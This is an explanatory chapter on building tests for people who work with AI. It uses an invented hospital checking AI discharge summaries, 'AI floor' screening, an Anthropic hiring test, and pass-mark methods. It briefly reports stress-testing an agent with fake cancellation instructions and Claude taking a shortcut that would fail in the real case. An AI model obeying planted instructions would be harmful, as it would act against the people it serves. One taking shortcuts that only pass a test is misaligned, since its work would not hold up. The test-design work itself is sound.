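Once the hospital knows what it is certifying, it needs cases as hard as the ones on its wards. People who write cases from memory tend to produce textbook ones. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test for AI agents, instead takes most of its 240 projects from work that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the original brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The median project had taken 11.5 hours. Mazeika and colleagues checked that completion times matched those of a random sample of jobs on the freelancing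 platform Upwork, a comparison that few designers of tests for people make.

Human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. Detailed checklists had proved inadequate because work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. When the index appeared in October 2025, judges accepted the best agent's work on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported a best result of 15.8%, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3%. The projects hadn't become any easier for a person working alone. A record of how hard a task is for someone with AI therefore needs a date and the model's name.

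Even when tasks come from real jobs, convenience can affect which ones are chosen. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required contact with other people, and ones whose results their judges couldn't easily view. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, object that the remaining tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not imply that AI could do a whole job. The hospital would make the same compromise if it dropped every summary that required a phone call to confirm a dose, and serious errors may be most common in those summaries.

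Koehler (2011), in *Proficiency Tests to Estimate Error Rates in the Forensic Sciences*, describes a sampling procedure that would also suit tests of AI-assisted work. Test designers draw a random sample from a database of all cases over some period, such as five years. They write new cases that resemble the sampled ones, rate their difficulty on an agreed scale to confirm the match, and use each new case only once. The designers should have no stake in the results, and some should be trained in statistics and research methods.

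It is better for the hospital to collect errors from a random sample of drafts than from its incident reports, because reported errors are the ones somebody noticed and are probably easier to find than the rest. The sample should come from the version of the AI now in use, and experts should check each draft against the record. At a rate of 2%, they would have to read about 2,000 drafts to find forty serious errors. A compromise that takes less expert time is to read a few hundred drafts, learn what kinds of errors occur, and then add known errors of those kinds, called *planted errors*, to drafts the experts have already verified.

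A simple random sample would also make a poor test. A hundred random drafts contain two serious errors on average, but there is a 13% chance that they contain none, in which case someone who signed them all unread could get a perfect score. The hospital should therefore divide errors into groups, or *strata*, by how common and how harmful they are, and include more of the rare and dangerous ones than a random sample would. One doctor's results might look like this.

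| Kind of serious error | Share of serious errors on the wards | Number in the test | Number caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or frequency of an ordinary drug | 70% | 20 | 18 |
| Missing ordinary drug | 25% | 10 | 6 |
| Any error in a high-risk drug, such as methotrexate | 5% | 10 | 5 |

The doctor caught 29 of 40 errors, or 72.5%. That understates the share the doctor would catch in everyday work, because high-risk errors are more common in the test than on the wards. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.70 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.05 × 50%, or 80.5%. The hospital should report this figure together with the score of five out of ten for high-risk drugs, which barely affects the average. Weighting doesn't correct for changes in the doctor's behaviour during the test, since someone who finds an error in every second or third draft may read more carefully than usual.

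Correct drafts need the same attention. If they are all routine, even an overly suspicious doctor will raise few false alarms. Some should contain doses that look wrong but are right for that patient.

Experts then have to decide which answers are correct. Two senior pharmacists could each work from the full record, without seeing the other's conclusions or being told where anyone planted an error, and a third could examine their disagreements. If they still disagree, the hospital can keep the case and accept more than one answer.

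Finally, the hospital should record what made each case hard: the number of medicines, where in the record the decisive fact was, whether the error was an omission, and how plausible the wrong version looked. Peh and colleagues explain that designers who generate many questions from one template distinguish *radicals*, the features that change difficulty, from *incidentals*, features such as a patient's name that shouldn't change it. A hospital that knows the radicals can replace an old case with a new one of similar difficulty. It can also see whether cases with long medication lists have been disappearing from the test year after year.

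### Everyday error rates and the limits of ability

Cases that match the work are right for estimating how often a doctor misses errors in ordinary practice, but they are much less useful for finding the limits of that doctor's ability. The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Optimizing Human Performance in Crime Laboratories through Testing and Feedback* (2016) makes the same distinction. An assessor needs samples like those in routine casework to estimate an error rate, but needs samples hard enough to cause errors to find the conditions under which people start to fail. The Commission compares this second purpose to measuring the strength of a chain, which requires loading the chain until it breaks.

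Even a perfect score on routine cases leaves doubt about a person's true error rate. Koehler calculates that an examiner who makes no errors in 100 realistic comparisons could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%. Koehler therefore doubts that proficiency tests can establish individual error rates where errors are rare, and would use them to estimate a rate for the whole profession. An employer assessing one person can't rely on a profession-wide rate, but can reduce the doubt by concentrating the test on drafts that contain errors, as in the stratified sample.

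For a limit-finding test, the hospital would keep most features of the case the same and increase one, such as the number of medicines. Suppose doctors catch nine in ten serious errors in summaries with five or ten medicines, seven in ten with fifteen, and four in ten with twenty. The hospital could then send every summary with more than ten medicines to a second reader, regardless of which doctor signs it. The everyday test would rarely reveal this pattern, because few patients take twenty medicines.

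The hospital would badly understate its doctors' ability if it reported the four in ten as their normal hit rate, but relying on the everyday average would mistakenly let them sign the longest summaries alone. The Commission considers frequent failure a mark of a rigorous limit-finding test, and warns that forensic scientists may avoid such tests if courts use the results to discredit their routine work. Doctors have the same reason to be wary. The hospital should tell them beforehand whether a test is meant to find their limits or measure their everyday performance. It should use the everyday test, with high-risk errors counted separately, to decide who may sign alone.

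## Writing test tasks that the AI cannot pass alone

A discharge summary that is hard for a doctor to write may be easy for an AI. If candidates can use AI during the test, as they will in their jobs, their scores can mostly measure the AI, even when the cases come from real wards. If the hospital bans AI from the test, the scores will measure unaided performance, which is only a modest guide to how well the same person works with AI.

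Examiners faced a milder form of this problem when they allowed calculators in mathematics exams. Peh and colleagues note that the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US programme of school tests, classifies its mathematics questions by how they relate to the calculator. A calculator only computes, so the student still has to decide what to compute. But an AI can often do the whole task, so the examiner has to find out how often it passes each task without skilled help.

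### The AI floor

Peh and colleagues define a *cheap strategy* as a way of answering that takes little effort and none of the skill under test. The simplest is to paste the task into the AI and submit its reply. The AI floor, *c*, is the pass rate of the most successful cheap strategy for a given task and model.

Let *F* be the probability that a person can do the human part of the task, meaning whatever the AI doesn't do by itself. Assume that everyone who can do that part passes, and that everyone who can't falls back on the best cheap strategy and passes with probability *c*. The probability of passing, *P*, is then

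*P* = *F* + (1 − *F*)*c* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*

Someone with no skill still passes at the rate of the floor, and skill can only raise the pass rate from there. Suppose 60 out of 100 doctors can do the human part. If the floor is 0.5, half of the other 40 pass too, so a quarter of the 80 who pass lack the skill. If the floor is 0.1, 64 pass and only four of them lack the skill.

The formula has the same form as the *three-parameter logistic model*, which test designers use to allow for guessing on multiple-choice questions. A blind guess among four options succeeds about a quarter of the time, whereas an AI floor can be anywhere from zero to one. The formula rests on a simplifying assumption. Peh and colleagues acknowledge that real candidates mix strategies, edit parts of the AI's reply, and sometimes fail tasks they could do.

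If the task is to send out a safe summary from a randomly chosen draft, a doctor in the invented hospital can sign the draft without reading it and pass 98% of the time, so the floor is at least 98%.

### What a floor costs

Test designers call how much a task reveals about a person's ability its *information*. They calculate it by squaring the slope of the pass probability *P* with respect to ability, then dividing by *P*(1 − *P*), the variance of a pass-or-fail result. A floor of *c* multiplies that slope by 1 − *c*, because skill can only move the pass probability between *c* and one.

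When a person's ability matches the task's difficulty, *F* is one half. Without a floor, *P* is 0.5 and the variation is 0.25. With a floor of 0.5, *P* is 0.75 and the variation is 0.1875, three quarters of what it was. The floor also halves the slope, so the squared slope is a quarter of what it was. Information is the squared slope divided by the variation, so a third of it remains. Three tasks with a floor of 0.5 therefore give as much information at this ability as one task with no floor. For any floor *c*, the share of information that remains at this ability is (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*).

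The loss is greater for weaker candidates, whom the hospital most needs to identify. At any ability, the share of information that survives is 1 − *c*/*P*, where *c* is the floor and *P* is the candidate's chance of passing. Someone with a 10% chance of doing the human part passes a task with a floor of 0.5 about 55% of the time, and only 9% of the task's information about that person survives.

A randomly chosen draft has a floor of 0.98, so at its own difficulty it provides about 1% as much information as a draft with no floor. The hospital would need 99 such drafts to learn as much as it could from one with no floor. This is another reason to build the test mainly from drafts that contain errors.

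### Screening a task before anyone takes it

Test designers use candidates' answers to estimate guessing on multiple-choice questions. They can measure an AI floor, the score an unskilled candidate can get by relying on AI, before any candidate takes the test. To do this, they play the unskilled candidate themselves. Peh and colleagues call this the Copy & Paste Test, and their procedure works as follows.

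1. Fix the version of the model and its instructions, so that every candidate will work with the same AI.
2. List the cheap strategies open to a candidate, such as pasting the whole task, pasting it in pieces, passing each new message on to the AI, or making mechanical edits to the reply.
3. Run each strategy repeatedly with that exact model, and mark the results as if candidates had submitted them.
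4. Calculate how high each strategy's true pass rate could plausibly be, and reject or revise the task if any of these figures exceeds a ceiling chosen in advance.
5. Confirm that a careful person can get full marks, because a task that nobody can do also has a floor of zero.

The fourth step needs more runs than a designer might expect. A strategy with a true pass rate of 0.45 will fail five times in a row about 5% of the time, so five runs without a pass show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below 0.45. After *n* runs without a pass, the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. Getting the bound below 0.10 takes 29 runs without a pass.

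| Highest acceptable floor | Runs needed, if none passes | Tasks needed to match one with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 3.00 |
| 0.30 | 9 | 1.86 |
| 0.20 | 14 | 1.50 |
| 0.10 | 29 | 1.22 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 1.11 |

A designer who uses fewer runs may therefore need a longer test. A single pass in twenty runs also raises the upper bound on the floor from 0.14 to 0.22.

Checking several strategies gives a bad task more chances to look good by luck, so Peh and colleagues divide the 5% by the number of strategies. With four strategies, each needs 42 runs instead of 29, or 168 in all. That is a lot of marking for one task, but it is probably still less work than having every candidate sit extra tasks for years.

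Peh and colleagues don't yet do this much themselves. They work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test called the SIAA Standard. They routinely screen each task in the test with five runs of plain copying, which they say catches tasks the AI can do alone but doesn't certify a low floor.

### Difficulties that the AI removes

Between 24 and 30 October 2026, Peh and colleagues tested low-effort strategies in about 700 runs on early SIAA tasks, using a current commercial language model. The simulated candidate pasted everything at once in 326 runs and in pieces in 260. Most of the rest were single pastes or relays on tasks in which messages arrive as the candidate works. Many of the usual ways to make a task harder had no effect on the AI.

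| What the designers added | What the AI did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in a side panel or behind a button | Used them once the candidate had pasted them | Full marks in 5 of 5, on three tasks |
| A written rule to follow | Followed it | 10 of 10 |
| A calculation with several steps | Got it right | 5 of 5 |
| Inconsistent figures in the case materials | Spotted the inconsistency | 10 of 10 |
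| A faulty draft, together with its source | Fixed every error | 10 of 10 on one task, 5 of 5 on another |
| Pressure or disagreement | Took the careful course | Every run, on two tasks |

The result for errors in a draft is awkward for the hospital, because its test gives doctors a draft containing errors and the patient record to check it against. A doctor who signs the draft unread fails, so a designer who tried only that strategy would put the floor at zero. But a doctor who pasted the draft and the record into a chatbot and asked it to fix any mistakes might pass without knowing any pharmacology. Real patient records are probably longer and messier than the test materials, so the hospital would have to try this with its own cases.

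If it works and doctors have no second AI on the wards, the test should be supervised, with no chatbot available. If they do have one, the hospital should probably use it to check every draft before a doctor sees it, and build the test from the errors it misses.

Instructions meant to help candidates can help the AI more. One SIAA task included two sentences pointing to what the candidate should notice. The model mostly handed a decision back to the person entitled to make it when given those sentences, but recommended a course of action itself in seven or eight of ten runs without them. The sentences revealed what candidates should have had to work out for themselves. A discharge case that opens with "note the patient's poor kidney function" would have the same fault.

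The designers also tried to test delegation, the skill of keeping control of an AI that acts by itself. An AI agent worked through a scripted night of messages that included demands for refunds and fake instructions to cancel orders. It paid no refunds, made no wrong cancellations and followed no fake instructions, even when its own instructions were a single line. With an agent this cautious, even a candidate who writes poor instructions does no harm, so the test can't use harm to tell good delegators from bad ones.

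Peh and colleagues needed drafts with errors in them to test candidates' checking. They told the model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, but it refused in all five runs and sometimes gave an explanation that revealed the error. Their software now inserts the errors after the model has replied.

### Three reasons a floor stays low

Peh and colleagues classify tasks by what stops the AI from passing, because this affects how long the task will last.

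To pass a *structural* task, a candidate must do more than submit the AI's output, whichever model they use. They may need to use information that arrives after they have given the task to the AI, or take an action such as stopping an automated process. In a hospital version, the laboratory phones ten minutes into the task with a result that rules out one of the drugs in the draft. A candidate who has already sent the AI's version fails, but one who types the phone message into the AI may pass, so the designer still has to screen that strategy.

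A *habit-based* task depends on a mistake that the model tends to make and a careful person would remove. If the AI leaves an unfilled placeholder for the follow-up date in nine drafts out of ten, a candidate who copies the draft unchanged passes one time in ten. Candidates who rely on the AI no longer fail so often once they learn to search for the placeholder, or once the developer fixes the habit. In the simulations, the rate of such mistakes ranged from none in ten to ten in ten across tasks and versions.

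When candidates answer questions after the AI is off, the floor depends on whether someone without the skill can still answer, for instance by memorising the AI's reply before submitting it, rather than on the model. The questions also test only a narrow ability, because Peh and colleagues count an answer as right if it correctly describes the candidate's own work, even when the work is wrong. A doctor who wrongly prescribed methotrexate daily and accurately recalls doing so gets the question right, and loses marks only for the summary. The format may also favour people who read and write fluently, which an employer would need to check before relying on it.

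Fewer tasks survive a serious attempt to beat them than survive plain copying. Of the first 16 tasks for the SIAA bank, ten met the screening rule against plain copying through the work itself. Five relied entirely on questions answered with the AI off, and one had to be run without AI because no version of it defeated copying. Peh and colleagues then compared the ten with the strongest low-effort strategies they could construct from the same runs. Only three held up in every condition: two structural tasks, which the designers had admitted by reasoning alone, and one checking task. Three more held up only if the candidate pasted once and didn't relay later messages. The other four now depended on the questions answered with the AI off.

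A later grading test had better results, but it doesn't establish that the AI cannot pass the tasks alone. In November 2026, Peh and colleagues graded 155 runs of plain copying on 12 tasks. One run reached the passing standard, on a version they have since revised. Another 85 reached the basic level, which means the work was correct and safe but copied, and 69 fell below it. Each task had only about 13 runs on average, and 13 runs without a pass would show only that plain copying passes a task less than about 21% of the time. The test also left out the stronger strategies that had led to the removal of seven of the ten tasks.

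The simulated candidates may also have been unrealistically good. When the designers told an AI to play someone who shares too much data or checks too much, it mostly did careful work anyway. Real candidates may be careless in ways that no simulation produced, and they may find better shortcuts. Peh and colleagues plan a study in which they will tell some people to copy and others to work carefully.

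Their pass rates come from a single model, and an AI assistant marked the runs. The designers revised tasks until the tasks passed screening against that same model, which makes the final figures optimistic. Outsiders can't check the transcripts, which are kept secret because they contain questions still in use, and the institute has a commercial interest in the test. None of this affects the formula or the number of runs needed, which are ordinary statistics, so an employer can use both without accepting that the SIAA Standard works.

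### Screening again when something changes

A new model can raise or lower the floor of every habit-based task. Peh and colleagues therefore treat the test as a new version whenever the model or its instructions change. The designer repeats the screening and retires any task whose floor has risen too far. The designer also keeps some tasks from the old version and uses results on those to link the two scales, so that scores stay comparable.

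Small changes to a case, such as changing the patient's name, can matter as much. In one SIAA task, the designers added six facts to close gaps in the materials, without changing what the candidate had to do. When the simulated candidate pasted everything at once, the AI had made its habitual mistake nine times in ten before the change and made it four times in ten afterward, so the estimated pass rate for that strategy rose from 0.1 to 0.6. When the candidate pasted the materials in pieces, the AI still made the mistake every time. Each new version of a case therefore needs its own screening, even if doctors would find it identical to the last.

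The hospital may not control when its supplier updates the AI. It should at least ask for notice in the contract, and record the model's version with every test result.

### How Claude overtook a hiring test

Anthropic had to replace one of its hiring tests repeatedly as its Claude models improved. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, January 2026) describes three versions of the test, which was for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on specialised chips. Candidates had to rewrite a slow program for a simulated chip so that it finished in as few clock cycles as possible. They worked at home and could use AI.

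The original test gave candidates four hours and seems to have worked well. Over 1,000 people have taken the test since early 2024, and Anthropic has hired dozens of them. An early candidate who scored far above everyone else soon found a way around a software fault that was blocking a launch. That is only one case, and Hume gives no figures on how well scores predicted later work.

By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human result within the four-hour limit. Hume found where that model began to struggle and started a second version of the test there. The second version lasted several months and had a two-hour limit, mainly because four hours had been hard to schedule.

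Claude Opus 4.5 reached the second version's pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it wrongly concluded that it couldn't get past a memory bottleneck. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the missing trick, and by the end of the two hours it had matched the best human score. The person who set that score had also used an earlier Claude model heavily. Anyone who knows the achievable cycle count can give the model that hint without engineering skill, so a screening that only copied the task into the model would have underestimated what a candidate could get from it.

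Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports a still better result, higher than any human candidate had achieved within the two hours. The result came from making several attempts and selecting among them. Candidates can do the same wherever the test shows them their score as they work. If one attempt passes 20% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts passes 67% of the time. Repeated attempts therefore belong on the list of low-effort strategies for any such test.

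Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume expected a ban to be hard to enforce, and thought that people who still contribute at work alongside AI should be able to show this in a test. Others suggested passing only candidates who did much better than Claude alone. But people typically spent half of the two hours understanding the problem, and Claude would be far ahead by then, so a candidate's best strategy might have been to let Claude do the work and watch.

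Hume next tried a harder problem, based on difficult real work that involved rearranging data on a chip. Claude found a shortcut that wouldn't have worked in the real case. Once the shortcut was blocked, Claude got stuck, but it solved the problem after Hume allowed it more time to think. Engineers working on many kinds of chips have struggled with this problem, so Claude had probably learned from a lot of their work.

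The third version consists of puzzles that use a tiny, very restrictive instruction set, unlike anything most programmers have seen. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle Hume tried on it. Colleagues who knew less about the puzzles then checked that people could still beat the model. This check is the fifth step of the screening procedure. Early scores agreed well with the quality of candidates' past work, but Hume regretted that the puzzles no longer resembled the job and wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have".

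The puzzles depend on a weakness in a particular model, so, like habit-based tasks, they stay useful only briefly. Results on the earlier test, which Anthropic published as an open challenge, suggest how fast such weaknesses can disappear. The investment firm Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* lists 1,363 cycles for Claude Opus 4.5 and 999 for the later Claude Fable 5, where fewer is better. Each figure is a single result under particular conditions, and newer models may have learned from solutions posted online.

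Another hiring manager at Anthropic has stopped setting coding tests. Rieseberg (2026), in *Hunger beats tenure*, explains that small coding challenges were once a weak but useful predictor of success, but Claude is now better at them and the team's most effective people succeed regardless of how well they do on them. *A proposal* (2026) points out that many reports wrongly described this decision as a company-wide policy. Dropping a test with a floor near one loses little information, but the employer then needs other evidence.

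*A proposal* suggests giving candidates one AI that plays a customer and another that writes the software, to see which candidates work out what the customer needs. This is close to a structural task, because candidates learn the important facts only if they ask. A candidate could still have the second AI write the questions, pasting in the customer's replies, so an employer would have to screen for that.

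### Keeping the test close to the job

As models improve, screening out the tasks that the AI can do may leave tasks that have less and less to do with the job. Hume describes performance engineers who now spend their time on difficult debugging, designing systems, verifying results and simplifying Claude's code, none of which is easy to test in two hours. A puzzle with a low floor covers little of this work directly. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that the company's hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment over technical expertise. Autonomy and judgment are also hard to test with a short puzzle.

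People no longer need to be good at some of the tasks that AI can do alone, but a few successful runs are poor evidence that a task is one of these. By the earlier calculation, an AI that succeeds ten times out of ten could still be failing up to 26% of the time. Even an AI that is right 98% of the time gives the invented hospital one dangerous draft a day, although its errors are rare enough to make a randomly chosen draft almost useless for testing doctors.

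The hospital can keep its test realistic by using the parts of ward work that the AI doesn't handle. It can save drafts in which the AI made a serious error that an AI check also missed, and give doctors those drafts, since a new run might not repeat the error. It can also have the laboratory call in the middle of a case, or include a decision that belongs to the patient's consultant. The hospital still needs to screen each task with the AI that candidates will use.

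## Setting the pass mark

The hospital now has test drafts that resemble its own drafts and that a chatbot can't check alone. It still has to decide what score allows a doctor to sign without a second reader. The hospital will trust doctors who miss dangerous errors if the mark is too low, and will make good doctors wait for second readers they don't need if it is too high. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* counts more than thirty methods of choosing a mark, and they can give very different marks for the same test.

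### Asking experts about a borderline candidate

The *Angoff method*, named after the test theorist William Angoff, relies on a panel of judges who know the work. They imagine a borderline candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. For each task, every judge estimates the probability that this person would succeed. The pass mark *C* is the sum of the average estimates:

*C* = Σᵢ *p̄ᵢ*, where *p̄ᵢ* = (1/*J*) Σⱼ *pᵢⱼ*

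Here *J* is the number of judges and *pᵢⱼ* is judge *j*'s estimate for task *i*. Suppose a test contains ten planted errors. The judges' estimates average 0.95 for each of four wrong doses, 0.80 for each of four wrong stop dates, and 0.50 for each of two missing medicines. The sum is 3.8 + 3.2 + 1.0 = 8.0, so the pass mark is eight out of ten.

An Angoff pass mark is lower for a harder test, so candidates aren't penalised for sitting a difficult version. But the judges only predict what a borderline doctor would do. In the example, they accept that this doctor fails to notice half of the missing medicines, and nobody has asked how many patients that would harm. *Standard setting anchor statements* (Burr, Martin and colleagues, 2021) objects to the method's reliance on difficulty and proposes that judges rate how important it is for candidates to know each item.

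Judges also disagree. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), ten teachers at a Dubai medical school rated the same 120 questions after two hours of joint training. Their pass marks averaged 69% but ranged from 59% to 81%. *Insights into the Angoff method* describes an earlier study in which discussion brought judges' estimates closer to each other, but no closer to how candidates performed.

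Five language models given the same materials produced almost the same average as the teachers and varied less among themselves. Models may be useful as a second opinion, though they can also agree because they share a mistake. For AI-assisted work, a judge who pictures the borderline candidate working alone will underestimate the candidate's chances on a task with a high AI floor and set the mark too low.

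### Starting from real candidates

Other methods use the scores of people who have taken the test. In the *borderline-group method*, an examiner watches each candidate and gives an overall verdict as well as a score. The pass mark is the average score of the candidates judged borderline. In the *contrasting-groups method*, the designer compares the scores of people already considered competent with the scores of people who aren't, and sets the pass mark where the two curves cross. The designer can move the mark away from the crossing if passing a weak candidate is worse than failing a good one (Jørgensen, Konge and Subhi, 2018, *Contrasting groups' standard setting for consequences analysis in validity studies*).

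The groups are often tiny. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a colonoscopy assessment with 11 trainees and 10 experienced practitioners, seven of whom failed one of its two cases. The hospital would also have to decide who belongs in the competent group. If it chose its consultants, it would be assuming that senior doctors are good at checking AI drafts, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

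In *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025) applied four methods of setting a pass mark to one test, in which physiotherapy students help a patient move in bed. They then calculated how many of 92 earlier students would have passed under each method.

| Method | Pass mark | Earlier students who would pass |
|---|---|---|
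| Angoff | 67.8% | 98.9% |
| Patient safety | 85.0% on safety items, 66.1% on the rest | 96.7% |
| Contrasting groups | 83.3% | 71.7% |
| Borderline group | 86.1% | 60.9% |

Different people set the Angoff and borderline-group marks, which may explain part of the gap. The gap between methods can also be smaller. *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training* reports marks between 63.4% and 70.6% from three methods. Still, an organisation that reports only its pass mark leaves out its choice of method, which could decide the result for more than a third of its candidates.

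Tappan and colleagues favour the patient-safety method, in which judges first agree which items are essential for safety and then set a separate, higher mark for those. Examiners' overall verdicts followed students' scores on the safety items more closely than they followed total scores. The examiners failed only 12 students, so the size of this difference is very uncertain.

Once a panel has agreed on a pass mark, the mark still has to be adjusted for luck in the scores. The usual measure of that luck is the *standard error of measurement*, which is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − *r*), where *r* is the test's reliability. In the Dubai exam it was 15 × √0.09, or 4.5 percentage points. Kassab and colleagues subtracted it from the pass mark, which protects candidates from failing through bad luck. *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* describes a clinical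 exam whose designers added it. A hospital that is about to remove the second reader has good reason to add it too, because a higher mark protects patients from candidates who would otherwise pass through good luck.

### Choosing how many should pass

An employer could avoid all this by passing the best 80% of candidates, but that is a *relative* standard. *Standard setting* explains that each person's result under such a standard depends on how the others did. Four in five of the hospital's doctors would still pass if they all became complacent and their hit rates fell from 90% to 60%, and one in five would still fail if excellent training raised everyone to 99%.

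Some standards are less obviously relative. Kassab and colleagues also tried a formula that starts from the score expected by guessing and adds 60% of the distance from there to the 95th-percentile score. On their exam, guessing earns 30 of 120 marks. If the 95th-percentile score is 110, the pass mark is 78, but if that score falls to 90 the next year, the pass mark drops to 66. Lowering the pass mark is sensible if the exam was harder that year but dangerous if the students were worse.

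Relative standards are suitable for choosing among applicants for a fixed number of jobs. They don't measure safety, because the errors a doctor misses harm patients no matter how many colleagues miss more.

### Working back from tolerable harm

For the discharge summaries, the hospital can start with the number of dangerous drafts it is prepared to let through each year. If doctors check *N* drafts a year, a share *e* of them contain a serious error, and the doctors' hit rate is *H*, they will miss *N* × *e* × (1 − *H*) dangerous drafts. Fifty drafts a day at an error rate of 2% gives 365 dangerous drafts a year. Doctors who catch 75% of them miss about 91, and those who catch 90% miss about 37. To miss no more than 12, they would have to catch almost 97%.

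The calculation doesn't determine which number is tolerable. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* describes setting a pass mark as policy-making, not a mathematical technique. Working backwards at least makes the policy visible, because a hospital board can discuss whether 37 missed errors a year is acceptable, though it would never discuss whether 0.50 is the right Angoff estimate for a missing medicine.

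The weak point of this method is the AI's error rate, which the hospital has to estimate and which can change when the AI is updated. If a new version halved the rate, doctors who caught 80% of errors would miss no more errors than doctors who catch 90% now. That could justify a lower pass mark, although rarer errors may be easier to overlook.

### Compared with whom?

A comparison makes it easier to choose a tolerable number of errors. The most natural minimum is the performance of a competent person working without AI, since patients shouldn't be worse off than before the AI arrived. But that can be a low standard where the AI is strong. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55% of the time, people advised by an AI 69%, and the AI alone 73%. The advised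 people easily beat the unaided standard but did worse than the AI alone. When the researchers who ran that experiment asked people to classify photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

The hotel reviews were closer to the average result. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust the AI.

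Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) synthesize 420 papers on generative AI and find the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments had tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of their work.

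The shortfall may partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and reports that participants were told whether their answers were right in only ten of them. Human–AI combinations tended to do better in those ten, especially when the AI also explained its advice. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so something else may account for the difference. But a reviewer who never learns which drafts were wrong can hardly learn when to distrust the AI, and a hospital can give reviewers that feedback before it tests them.

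The AI's performance alone is therefore a good baseline for checking whether review is worth having. If most doctors' reviewed drafts are no safer than unreviewed ones, the arrangement is probably at fault, and a higher pass mark would only fail more doctors. The performance of the best available combination of people and AI is a useful goal for whoever designs the work but a poor pass mark for an individual, because it may depend on things a candidate doesn't control, such as the software, the feedback, or how people and AI divide the task. Individual pass marks should be based on the tolerable error rate and never be lower than the level of a competent doctor without AI.

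### Turning the target into d′

Suppose the hospital decides that doctors must catch at least 90% of serious errors while wrongly changing no more than 5% of sound drafts. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people notice things, combines these two rates into a single measure of skill. The theory assumes that every draft arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the doctor acts when the suspicion passes a threshold. Sound drafts and faulty drafts each produce a bell curve of suspicion, with the faulty ones higher on average. The measure *d′* (d-prime) is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. With *H* for the hit rate and *FA* for the false-alarm rate,

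*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For the hospital's target, *z*(0.90) is 1.28 and *z*(0.05) is −1.64, so *d′* is about 2.93. A doctor who changes every draft has a *d′* of zero, as does one who changes drafts at random.

But *d′* shouldn't be the pass mark on its own. A doctor who catches 98% of errors and wrongly changes 19% of sound drafts also has a *d′* of 2.93, and so does one who catches only 70% but wrongly changes fewer than 1%. The three are equally good at telling faulty drafts from sound ones and differ only in how readily they act. The hospital should therefore set a limit for each rate, and use *d′* to work out how a doctor who fails to meet either limit needs to improve. Someone with a high *d′* and too many false alarms may only need to raise their threshold for changing a draft, while someone with a low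 *d′* has to learn to recognise the errors.

### Why false alarms must count

With a 5% false-alarm rate, a doctor at the hospital who just meets the target catches an average of 0.9 dangerous drafts a day and wrongly changes about 2.5 sound ones, so nearly three in four of the changes are mistakes. Review removes serious errors from 1.8% of all drafts and makes wrong changes to 4.9%. If more than about 37% of those wrong changes created a new serious error, patients would be safer if doctors didn't review the AI's drafts.

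The right balance depends on how bad each mistake is. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for the best threshold, which is based on the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss, and on how rare errors are. For this target, it implies that missing a serious error is about 29 times as bad as wrongly changing a sound draft. If a false alarm only means a call to the ward, the ratio should probably be higher, and doctors should query many more drafts. If it means deleting a drug the patient needs, 29 may be too high. The test should therefore count queries separately from changes.

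### How many drafts a test needs

On a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound drafts, the measured *d′* of a doctor who performs exactly at the target has a standard error of about 0.27, by the approximation Gan and Gan use. The 95% range is roughly 2.4 to 3.5, which corresponds to catching 77% to 97% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Even this test takes nearly 17 hours at five minutes a draft.

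More than half of the uncertainty comes from the sound drafts, because false alarms are rare. Using 400 sound drafts cuts the standard error to 0.20 but adds another 25 hours. Scores of 0% and 100% also need a correction, because *z* is infinite at both. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of errors to catch, so someone who catches ten out of ten counts as catching 95%.

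Most employers will want something much shorter. The table compares two doctors, one who catches 75% of serious errors and one who catches 90%, assuming all the planted errors are equally hard.

| Planted errors | Pass mark | Chance that the 75% doctor passes | Chance that the 90% doctor fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 53% | 7% |
| 10 | 9 | 24% | 26% |
| 40 | 34 | 10% | 10% |
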